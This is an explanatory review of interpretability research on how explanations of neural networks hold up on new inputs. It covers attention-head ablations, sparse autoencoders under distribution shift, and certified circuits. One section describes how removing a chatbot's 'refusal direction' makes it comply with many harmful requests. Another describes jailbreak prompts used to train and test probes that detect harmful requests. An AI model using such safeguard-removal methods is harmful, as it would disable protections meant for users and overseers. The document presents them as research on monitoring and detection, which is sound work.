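To test whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues disabled every head in a network by forcing it to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on test strings were large and went in both directions. Networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, as expected, while those with sign-matching heads followed it more. This indicates that the sign-matching heads had been weakening the rule, even though their presence predicts that a network will follow it. Ablating one head at a time, or using average attention instead of even attention, gave the same pattern.

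This result held when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on test strings. When they instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The heads that predict the rule may therefore support it more than the first result suggests.

The two classifications differ partly because some heads change type. On test strings, 25% of the sign-matching heads consistently favoured violations, the opposite of what their description predicts. The familiar strings could not have tested the description in this case, because any familiar string that contains a violation has unequal counts and so never ends at depth zero, whereas every test string does. The familiar strings show what a head does when the final depth is negative or positive. The definition of sign-matching groups zero with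 the positive numbers, but these heads may group it with the negative ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that it is hard to describe a mechanism so that the description still holds on new kinds of input. Here, a description covering only strings with unequal counts would have been safe.

The effect of ablation on familiar strings also correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on test strings. Li and colleagues propose that networks contain backup circuits that compensate for an ablation on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. Language models do have backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), researchers gradually turned down the main heads that GPT-2 small uses to name who receives an object. The output of the known backup heads grew steadily and was 15% larger once the main heads were off, while randomly chosen heads barely changed.

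A simpler explanation is possible for the bracket networks. A network can count using only uniform attention, by averaging a positive number for each opening bracket and a negative number for each closing bracket. Counting is enough to label every familiar string, so this ablation can leave intact the only mechanism those strings require, whether or not the network has a backup. Test strings always have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the network's answer on them depends on whatever else it computes.

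The strength of an ablation can also vary with the data. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), setting an activation to zero or to an average changes it by a different amount on each prompt. So finding no effect on familiar inputs is only weak evidence that the ablated component is unimportant on others.

### Networks that turn statements into questions

In a revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues added 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the network should move "does" to the front. It can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. These are the same word in every training sentence, but they differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct question starts with "Does" and the simpler first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't".

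All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences. They had the same architecture and differed essentially only in their random seeds, but they split into two clusters on the new sentences. Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 networks, 76% of which mostly followed the main-clause rule. Judging by the published figures, about 40% of the other 20 networks did too, so the presence of such a head is a useful but fairly weak predictor of whether a network follows that rule.

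One reason may be that the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary in sentences like those used in training, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would also attend to the main one.

Ablating these heads changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and every network remained perfect on familiar sentences. The ablations therefore gave no sign that the heads supported the rule or worked against it.

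### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist, meaning that they judge a scientific concept by how well it predicts observations, whether or not it corresponds to a real mechanism. On this view, a hierarchical head is worth knowing about if it helps predict what a network will do with new strings, even if the network does not use it to apply the rule. They point out that geneticists also rely on correlations, such as one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers, and that editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had already used the bracket task to challenge the idea that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour, in a workshop paper titled *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*.

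This resembles the pragmatic approach that Joshi and colleagues criticise. They want claims tied to causal evidence, because probes fail under distribution shift and model edits can revert when someone paraphrases the prompt. In safety-critical uses, people need to know why a method works so they can check the assumption it depends on.

The bracket networks partly support this objection. Hierarchical heads became a worse predictor under new training settings, and the correlation does not show how much worse they would be for a different architecture. However, ablation results on familiar strings did not hold for new strings either, so causal evidence needs the same testing. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features with a causal role in language models were the most robust predictors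 of correct answers, as a later section discusses.

The evidence an explanation needs depends on its use. A correlation can be enough to forecast a network's behavior if someone has checked it on similar models, but it is not enough to guide a repair. An engineer who disabled sign-matching heads to stop a network from following the nesting rule might strengthen the rule instead.

If explanations are judged by how well they predict behaviour, they should also beat easier ways of predicting it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. For the bracket networks, the easiest method is to run them on the test strings. Predictions from activations are most useful when nobody knows which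 inputs to try.

### From many small networks to one large model

A population study measures how often an internal pattern accompanies a behaviour among similarly trained models. Someone studying a single large model usually has no such population to compare it with, because training hundreds of copies would cost too much.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied what carries over from one model to another. He examined heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment in four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained with several random seeds at each size. The heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network was much less consistent. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for the heads that help the smallest Pythia model interpret ambiguous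 words. Performance developed similarly in every seed, but the key heads were in different layers. An explanation that names a particular layer may therefore apply to only one seed of a model.

Random seeds also affect how language models handle new inputs. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained Pythia models on facts about invented people and places, then asked them questions that required combining two of the facts. Copies of the 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their original seed answered between 30% and 54% of the questions correctly, and copies of the 160-million-parameter model answered between 21% and 32%. The average across copies is therefore a fairly poor guide to how well any one copy will do.

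Internal measurements can help with choosing between models. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) scored 48 image classifiers by comparing their circuits across visual styles. A high score means that the circuit for each class, such as dogs, stays similar when the style changes and remains distinct from the circuits for other classes. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on new styles, while the best of three older measures, which compare activations, reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their ranking approaches the true one as they sample more styles. The proof assumes that a more accurate model always has a higher average score, which they checked on their own set of models. The score does not estimate a model's accuracy, so it can only be used to compare models.

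Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to apply to large models, where individual heads tend to matter less. Outside artificial tasks, researchers also seldom know the possible rules in advance.

One can instead compare how a single model handles many inputs. De Varda and colleagues did this by using a model's circuit for sums written in digits to predict its errors on sums written in words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method did at least as well as two probes trained to predict correctness, and it needed no labelled examples. But the circuit must come from a format the model handles well, because the researchers found that circuits from sums the model could not solve had no predictive value for other formats.

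The finished model can also be compared with its own earlier checkpoints. A simple rule that governed its answers early in training may survive in the finished model, as the first-bracket check apparently did in 18 of the bracket networks. But many other one-layer networks seem to have gone through the same phase and ended up as pure counters. An early rule is therefore a good reason to test the finished model on inputs that the rule gets wrong, but it doesn't show that the rule survived.

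## Sparse autoencoders on text unlike their training data

The simplified bracket networks failed on new arrangements because they kept only the directions in which familiar activations varied most. Sparse autoencoders have a related weakness. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, to reproduce the network's activations on one collection of text. Leaving out a direction the network rarely uses on that text adds almost nothing to the average error, even if the network uses that direction constantly on other text.

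An explanation in terms of features can't include anything the dictionary lacks. The autoencoder will still produce a list of active features for a Russian sentence or a jailbreak, and nothing in the list indicates that something is missing.

### A web-text dictionary for a chatbot

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, compares two autoencoders for one small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both have 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), one from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other from a million chatbot conversations. Each autoencoder reproduced 81% of the variance in the chatbot's activations on the kind of text it was trained on. The chat autoencoder reproduced 74% on the Pile, and the Pile autoencoder reproduced 75% on chat.

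The Pile dictionary did much worse on one important behaviour, refusing harmful requests, than the seemingly modest loss of six or seven points would suggest. Subtracting the chatbot's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction", and removing this direction from the activations makes the chatbot comply with many harmful requests. A single chat feature approximated the refusal direction better than 32 Pile features did. The Pile features that contributed most included one for the ends of the chatbot's own replies and one for line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Removing the best chat feature suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the best Pile feature worked less well.

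The post's explanation is that the Pile contains plenty of harmful text but few harmful instructions, so a dictionary of this size is unlikely to learn a feature for them. The closest Pile feature seems to represent references to harm in general, and it often responds to words like "bomb". It would therefore be the wrong feature for a safety team to use to monitor refusals.

The training text mattered even more than the model. A dictionary trained on chat activations from the base model (the version before chat training) was better for refusal than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. But the study trained only one autoencoder per dataset, and chance strongly affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seeds shared just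 30% of their features. One missing feature is therefore weak evidence about the data. The chat dictionary's advantage is more convincing because it appeared on every measure in the post.

A mismatch can also arise within a single conversation. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), autoencoders trained only on the assistant's turns had errors 1.5 to 3 times larger on the user's turns. Training on both speakers' turns largely removed the difference.

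Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured larger drops. Their dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B was trained on educational web pages and explained 72% of the variance on general text, 57% on chemistry and 46% on Russian. A public dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B also did badly on chemistry but explained almost as much of the variance on Russian (66%) as on general text (67%). So you can't predict how well a given dictionary will handle a text just from knowing that the text is in Russian.

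Koriagin and colleagues then trained a small second autoencoder, with 1,024 features, to reproduce the original autoencoder's errors on the new kind of text. Adding its output raised the Qwen score on Russian to 73% and left the score on general text unchanged. When they instead retrained the whole original autoencoder on United Nations debates, its score on the debates rose from about 69% to 85%, but its score on general text fell from 72% to 52%.

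General dictionaries miss some fairly simple structure. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries with ones trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the general dictionaries had larger reconstruction errors, and a linear function of the activations could predict a larger share of that error. A dictionary can represent such structure, but the general ones' features represented other things.

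### Measuring the mismatch

All of these comparisons required someone to suspect a particular kind of text and test it. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues propose a geometric measure of the mismatch that needs only a batch of unlabeled activations from the new text.

Write $h$ for an activation, a list of $d$ numbers. The second-moment matrix is the average of $hh^\top$ over a body of text:

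$$M = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top].$$

The eigenvectors of the activations' second-moment matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the average squared size of the activations along that direction. The $r$ directions with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace, which contains most of the activations' squared size if $r$ is large enough. A similar calculation on the dictionary finds the $r$ directions along which its features are most concentrated, and these span the explainer subspace.

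Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto a subspace, which keeps the part of an activation inside that subspace and discards the rest. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the projection for the new text and the projection for the dictionary:

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F = \sqrt{2\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sin^2\theta_i}.$$

The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. The gap is zero when the subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ when they are perpendicular.

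Suppose activations have two components and $r$ is 1. On familiar text, the eigenvalue is 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, and the dictionary's main direction is horizontal. On new text, the eigenvalues are the same, but both directions have turned by 30°. The gap is then $\sqrt2 \sin 30° \approx 0.71$, half its largest possible value.

The projection loss is the average squared size of what the projection discards. If the dictionary had turned with the activations, it would lose only the weaker direction, for a loss of 1. Because it stayed horizontal, it loses

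$$4\sin^2 30° + 1\cos^2 30° = 1.75.$$

Lim and colleagues prove that the gap limits this excess loss from both sides:

$$\frac{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dict}})-L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2,$$

where $L$ is the projection loss on the new text and the eigenvalues also come from the new text. The proof adds up what the dictionary misses. A misaligned dictionary covers less of the strong directions and, because its subspace has the same number of dimensions, correspondingly more of the weak ones. The total amount exchanged is $\Delta^2/2$. Each unit costs at least the difference between the weakest strong direction and the strongest weak one, and at most the difference between the strongest and the weakest of all.

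In the two-dimensional example, the amount exchanged is 0.25 and each unit adds exactly 3 to the excess, so both limits equal the true excess of 0.75. A third direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1 would make the limits differ. The excess would be 0.75 if the dictionary's direction leaned towards the middle direction and 0.975 if it leaned towards the weakest.

The limits can be far apart in a language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction dominates the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B. Autoencoders for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. With figures like these and $r = 64$, the upper limit is at least tens of thousands of times the lower one, so a given gap is compatible with almost any excess loss.

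A further result connects the gap to the change in the second-moment matrix. If the dictionary matches the familiar active subspace exactly, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{familiar}}\rVert_F,$$

where $\gamma$ is the difference between the $r$th and the next eigenvalue on familiar text. In the example this gives a limit of 1.41, which is the largest value that $\Delta$ can have anyway. The limit becomes informative for smaller rotations. At 10° it is 0.49, and the true gap is 0.25.

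Real dictionaries don't match the familiar subspace exactly, so the theory's limit on the gap is the sum of their initial misalignment and the distance the active subspace moves. Lim and colleagues measured both quantities for two language models with $r = 64$, where the gap can be at most 11.31. Even in the most favourable of their twelve cases, the active subspace had moved by 5.65 and the initial misalignment was 5.89. Their sum, 11.54, exceeds the largest possible gap, so the theory doesn't constrain the gap in any of the cases. Nevertheless, the measured gaps were larger for the kinds of text that changed the second-moment matrix more.

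### Tests on three kinds of new text

Lim and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder for each of two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. A transcoder is a similar tool that takes the input to one block of the network and reconstructs the block's output. The training text resembled each model's own training data. The new text consisted of web pages collected after the model's training data was collected, companies' financial filings, and prompts designed to make a model hallucinate.

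They also realigned each dictionary to the new text by rotating it into the new active subspace and then, usually, adjusting the individual features to fit about 2,000 activations. The method does not change the encoder, which determines how strongly each feature is active. With the settings already chosen, the calculation takes less than three seconds, whereas retraining Pythia's dictionary took about four hours.

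To evaluate a dictionary, they replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction, removed the 32 most important features, and measured how far the model's score for the expected word fell. They divided this drop by the change from removing every feature. A result of 1 means removing the 32 features had as large an effect as removing every feature.

| Dictionary | Text | Gap | Score, unadapted | Score, realigned |
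|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | Familiar | 5.89 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| | Newer web text | 6.17 | 1.02 | 1.49 |
| | Financial filings | 9.79 | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| | Hallucination prompts | 9.97 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Pythia transcoder | Familiar | 7.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| | Newer web text | 8.72 | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| | Financial filings | 10.75 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| | Hallucination prompts | 10.46 | 1.02 | 1.69 |
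| Pythia autoencoder | Familiar | 9.95 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| | Newer web text | 10.20 | 1.54 | 1.68 |
| | Financial filings | 11.10 | 1.69 | 1.95 |
| | Hallucination prompts | 11.03 | 1.43 | 1.89 |

The gaps are for the unadapted dictionaries. The familiar text comes from the same source as the training data but was held out of training. Realignment raised the score in every row. On new text, it also beat retraining, fine-tuning, and the added autoencoder of Koriagin and colleagues in nearly every comparison.

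The comparison with familiar text, in an appendix, gives less support to the idea that the shift damaged the dictionaries. Of the nine rows with new text, only the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts has an unadapted score clearly below its score on familiar text. Both unadapted Pythia dictionaries mostly scored higher on new text. Replacing Pythia's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.025 on familiar text and by 0.017 to 0.025 on new text, so that measure doesn't show damage either.

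The scores may not be comparable across kinds of text, since some words are easier to predict than others. A higher score also probably doesn't always mean a more faithful explanation. A score of 1.95 means that removing 32 features lowered the word's score almost twice as much as removing all of them, so the remaining features must have been lowering the word's score. Realignment also has some advantage because its settings were chosen partly by the same metric, measured on other prompts from the same source.

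Realignment even helped on familiar text. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the sample's geometry, which differs slightly from that of the whole training set. Refitting a dictionary to improve this score may also raise the score on any text. But the improvement was at least about twice as large on each kind of new text as on familiar text, so part of the improvement on new text probably comes from correcting for the shift.

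The evidence from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, is limited. With a public dictionary of 131,072 features, realignment raised the score on hallucination prompts from 0.789 to 0.794. Lim and colleagues did not test this model on the other kinds of text.

### Is the gap a breakdown signal?

The faithfulness gap predicts an explanation's error less reliably than nearness to the breakdown scale does in physics. For the GPT-2 transcoder, the gap was almost the same on financial filings and hallucination prompts, but the unadapted score was 1.03 on the filings and 0.74 on the prompts.

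An experiment on the hallucination prompts applied the two steps of realignment separately. It used $r = 32$, for which the largest possible gap is 8.

| Version of the GPT-2 transcoder | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Features refitted, no rotation | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but produced by far the worst score. It moves the features into the right subspace, but their positions there are determined only by keeping them as close as possible to the old dictionary. The encoder still activates the same features, which may now contribute the wrong directions for the prompts on which they are active. Lim and colleagues state that their guarantee covers projection loss, not improvement in the causal scores. Rotation is not always harmful, since they used it alone for all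 three GPT-2 autoencoder results and still improved on the unadapted dictionary.

For sparse autoencoders, the gap also cannot grow much, because its maximum is 11.31 and it was already 9.76 for GPT-2 and 9.95 for Pythia on familiar text. On financial filings, the GPT-2 autoencoder's gap was 10.98. A randomly chosen 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would give about 10.8, so by this measure the dictionary was aligned no better than chance.

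That can't be a fair description of the dictionary, because its 24,576 features almost certainly span all 768 dimensions. The explainer subspace captures only the directions where those features are most concentrated, and it doesn't account for how often each feature is active.

The gap can also understate the effect of a shift. In the two-dimensional example, if the weaker eigenvalue rises from 1 to 3 and the directions don't turn, the projection loss triples but the gap stays at zero. Lim and colleagues call this part of the loss irreducible because no other subspace of the same size would do better, but someone relying on the explanation would still want to know about it.

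Finally, the gap describes a batch of activations. A single activation has only one direction, so it can't define a 64-dimensional subspace. In the two-dimensional example, adding one activation of typical size, at 45°, to 2,000 others would turn the leading direction by about 0.02°, so one jailbreak in a day of ordinary traffic would go unnoticed. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each input by its reconstruction error and its unusual features, an approach closer to the detectors in a later section.

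An operator could still use a batch measure to detect a change in the traffic as a whole. Comparing the two active subspaces directly, without the dictionary, seems better for this purpose. With the GPT-2 autoencoder, the distance between the subspaces was 4.83 for newer web text and 10.33 for financial filings, while the faithfulness gap rose only from 9.75 to 10.98. To use this distance to define a domain of validity, someone would have to measure how an explanation's error grows with it. Lim and colleagues did something like this in a small artificial network, where the faithfulness gap and the reconstruction error rose together as they gradually changed the inputs.

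### The same feature with a different effect

After realignment, a feature activates on the same inputs as before and just as strongly, but it adds a different direction to the reconstruction. An explanation that names the feature may therefore need to change.

Lim and colleagues give the example of a prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American". They measured how much more three features favoured nationality words than unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 after realignment. Although the network is identical, these features therefore appear to work against nationality words under the original dictionary and in favour of them under the realigned one. The realigned version fits the expected answer better, but the researchers had chosen the three features for their effect in that version.

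A second test avoided this bias. It used nine features, three each for nationalities, first names and professions, chosen on familiar text with the original dictionary. On unseen hallucination prompts, realignment preserved the sign of a feature's effect in 93% to 96% of cases, and the effects before and after realignment correlated at 0.86 to 0.93. This is fairly reassuring for features with a clear meaning. Lim and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for features in general, so it is safest to retest every feature that an explanation names.

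### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test of sparse autoencoders under distribution shift. They built probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google chatbot. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, and the final test used two others, along with harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected a probe limited to a few features to pick up the essential concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training prompts.

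The result was the reverse. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on the new jailbreaks. Probes on about 20 features did nearly as well on familiar prompts but were clearly worse on new ones. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions to find out whether the dictionary had lost relevant information. These probes performed worse than a probe on the raw activations by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on new ones. Fine-tuning reduced the gap on new prompts only to 0.039. Testing only on familiar prompts would have made the missing part of the activations seem unimportant.

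In the comments on the post, the researcher Sam Marks objected that the probes limited to a few features were a poor test of dictionaries. He thought even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts. He would prefer a test in which people inspect the features and exclude those that look irrelevant. Smith and colleagues had already noted that a dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as essential ones. Marks's objection is good, but it doesn't explain the loss from reconstruction, because the probes used to measure that loss were not limited to a few features.

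Other studies from that year were also discouraging. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that probes on features did not consistently beat simple alternatives across many datasets. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they performed inconsistently on other kinds of question. The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December, its leader, Nanda (2025), used *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to present the pragmatic approach mentioned in the first section as the team's new direction.

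### Attempts at more robust dictionaries

Some research suggests that better dictionary training can help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that adding a form of masking during training substantially improved feature-based probes on new data, though probes on the raw activations still did better.

Sparse autoencoders can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes training data in which one concept appears with a second, and the second with a third, but the first and third never appear together. In the study's artificial data, autoencoders failed to recover the underlying concepts, while sparse coding, an older method that searches for the best combination of features separately for each input, succeeded. A text can therefore be outside a dictionary's domain even if every concept in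 it was common in training.

Reconstruction scores don't reliably show whether a sparse autoencoder has learned the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that training for reconstruction doesn't guarantee how a feature will behave on unfamiliar inputs. A feature may correctly stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs and still fail to activate on many examples of the concept it is supposed to detect.

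More training data helps with some of these problems. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared training sets of 5 million to 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often stopped improving well before the largest size, but the features kept becoming more reproducible. Random samples of text generally gave better reconstruction, while deliberately varied samples often gave features that were easier to describe.

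## Explanations with a guaranteed region

The tests so far checked a finished explanation for inputs on which it failed. Other methods produce an explanation together with a region of inputs on which it is guaranteed to hold. The guarantee may be a proof for every point in the region or a statistical claim about most points in it.

### Rules and boxes for single predictions

The simplest versions explain one prediction at a time and do not use the model's internals. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a rule, called an anchor, that is almost always enough to determine the model's answer. In one example, a classifier labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad". If a sentence contains both words, the classifier should label it positive whatever the other words are. If either word is missing, the rule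 does not apply.

Write $f$ for the model and $x$ for the input. A rule $A$ that $x$ satisfies is an anchor if

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal D(\cdot \mid A)}\,[\,f(z) = f(x)\,] \ge \tau,$$

where $\mathcal D(\cdot \mid A)$ is a distribution of altered versions of $x$ that still satisfy the rule. This probability is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues required at least 95%. The rule's coverage is the share of all altered versions to which it applies. Their algorithm adds one condition at a time, estimates the precision by running the model on random samples, and prefers the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough.

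On data about incomes, reoffending and loans, anchors had an average precision of 93% to almost 100% on new cases, but the average anchor covered 1% to 29% of them. In a study with 26 students, a stated region mostly helped people see when an explanation did not apply. After seeing one anchor for the income model, the students made predictions for 43% of new cases, and all of those predictions were correct. After seeing one explanation from LIME, which approximates a model near one input by a weighted sum of that input's features, they made predictions for 89% of new cases, and 68% of those were correct.

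The precision depends on the choice of altered versions. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the other words with similar words of the same part of speech, keeping the sentence the same length. The sentence "It was bad, and not even funny" satisfies the rule, but it is not among the altered versions of "This movie is not bad", so the 95% does not apply to it. Anchors can also be too narrow to be useful. The income model put one person just above the threshold, with a probability of 57%, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions.

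Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, start from an existing explanation and look for the largest box around the input in which it stays accurate. If $g$ is the model and $e$ the explanation's prediction, they want the largest $w$ such that

$$1 - |g(x) - e(x)| \ge \theta$$

for every $x$ whose features each differ from the original by at most $w$. With $\theta = 0.75$, this is the domain of validity from the first section at a tolerance of 0.25, restricted to a box. The algorithm samples points in a box, enlarges the box if the explanation holds at all of them, and shrinks it otherwise.

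A finite sample can miss places where the explanation fails. If the explanation clearly fails in a share $p$ of the box, $Q$ random samples all miss that share with a probability of about $e^{-Qp}$. For a share of 0.1%, the probability is 37% with 1,000 samples and less than 0.01% with 10,000. In an artificial test with ten features, where the correct value of $w$ was 0.1, one version of the method returned 0.142 from ten samples and 0.1 from 10,000.

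Dhurandhar and colleagues also compared LIME with SHAP and found that LIME's boxes were typically much larger. SHAP usually matches the model exactly at the original input, but the match can worsen quickly nearby. For one credit applicant, LIME scored only 0.87 at the original input but stayed above 0.75 over a wider range. For another, it scored below 0.75 even at the original input, so it had no region. An explanation that is less accurate at the original input can therefore have a wider domain.

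### Circuits certified throughout a region

Neither method explains how the model computes its answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives this kind of guarantee for circuits. It uses proof, whereas researchers had checked the circuits in earlier sections only on sampled prompts.

Let $f_G(z)$ be the network's output on input $z$, and $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ the circuit's output when the components outside it have the fixed activations $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust if

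$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every $z$ in a set of balls around some reference inputs. In the experiments, a ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains every image in which no pixel differs from the reference image by more than $\epsilon$. The fixed activations are zeros, and $\delta$ limits the difference between the two scores for the correct class.

The second property concerns the removed components. A circuit is patching-robust if, on each reference input $x$,

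$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \alpha(z)) - f_G(x) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every $z$ in the region, where $\alpha(z)$ stands for the activations that the removed components have when the network runs on $z$. The circuit must therefore tolerate a whole range of replacement values, and a researcher no longer has to defend one choice, such as zero or an average.

A network with one input can show how the guaranteed region is limited. Suppose the network's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the circuit keeps only the first term. The second term is zero until $x$ exceeds 1, so the circuit matches the network exactly at the reference input 0.5, and tests at or near that input would not reveal the limit. Above 1, the circuit's error is $x-1$. With a tolerance of 0.25, the circuit therefore holds for all inputs up to 1.25, and the largest certifiable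 radius is 0.75.

To find such limits in larger networks, Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a region leads to a forbidden output. It computes bounds for each layer from those for the previous layer, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. A verifier normally checks one network, so they join the full network and the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The forbidden output is a difference of more than $\delta$ between the full network's output and the circuit's.

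In the example above, the network and the circuit both produce outputs between 0.9 and 2.1 for inputs within 0.2 of the reference. Bounding each output separately ignores the fact that they share an input, and would allow a difference of up to 1.2 although the two outputs are always equal.

For patching-robustness, the two halves have separate inputs. The full network receives $z$, which can be any input in the region, and the circuit receives the reference input $x$. Extra connections copy the activations of the removed components from the full network to the circuit.

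A greedy search finds the circuit. It starts with the whole network and goes through the components from the last layers to the first. For each component, the verifier checks whether the circuit would stay within $\delta$ without it, and if so, the search removes it. The ordinary version of this search compares the circuit with the network only on the reference images.

A greedy search can get stuck when two components cancel each other, because removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does no harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must have both kinds of robustness at once, the patching region contains the input region, and the verifier allows every combination of the removed components' possible values. Under these conditions, adding components to a valid circuit never breaks it, so the search ends with a circuit that breaks if any component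 or group of components is removed. A smaller circuit made of other components may still exist. In some runs on handwritten digits, a separate calculation of the smallest possible size matched the size of the circuit the search found, which proved that no smaller circuit existed.

### Ordinary and certified circuits compared

Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks. Three classify photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to account for only three images, which in the classification tasks came from a single class. The team produced at least 100 circuits per network with each version of the search, then used the verifier to check whether the ordinary circuits held throughout the region.

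| Network | Components | Radius | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuit: holds throughout region | Certified circuit: size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The components are neurons for MNIST and image filters for the others. Hadad and colleagues give the MNIST total as 31 in some places and 34 in others, and the layer sizes of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34. All the certified circuits held throughout the region, as certification guarantees, and they were at most about three components larger on average. The ordinary search took less than a second. These percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases that the verifier could not resolve within the time limit.

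The failure rates look alarming for such small regions. Most of the traffic-sign circuits failed within a radius of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The search method is probably part of the reason. It keeps removing components as long as the difference on the reference images is no more than $\delta$, so it tends to stop with the difference just under $\delta$, and a tiny change to the input can then push it over. Many of these circuits may exceed the tolerance only slightly. Searching with a stricter tolerance might avoid much of the problem, although it would not guarantee that a circuit stays within the required tolerance throughout the region.

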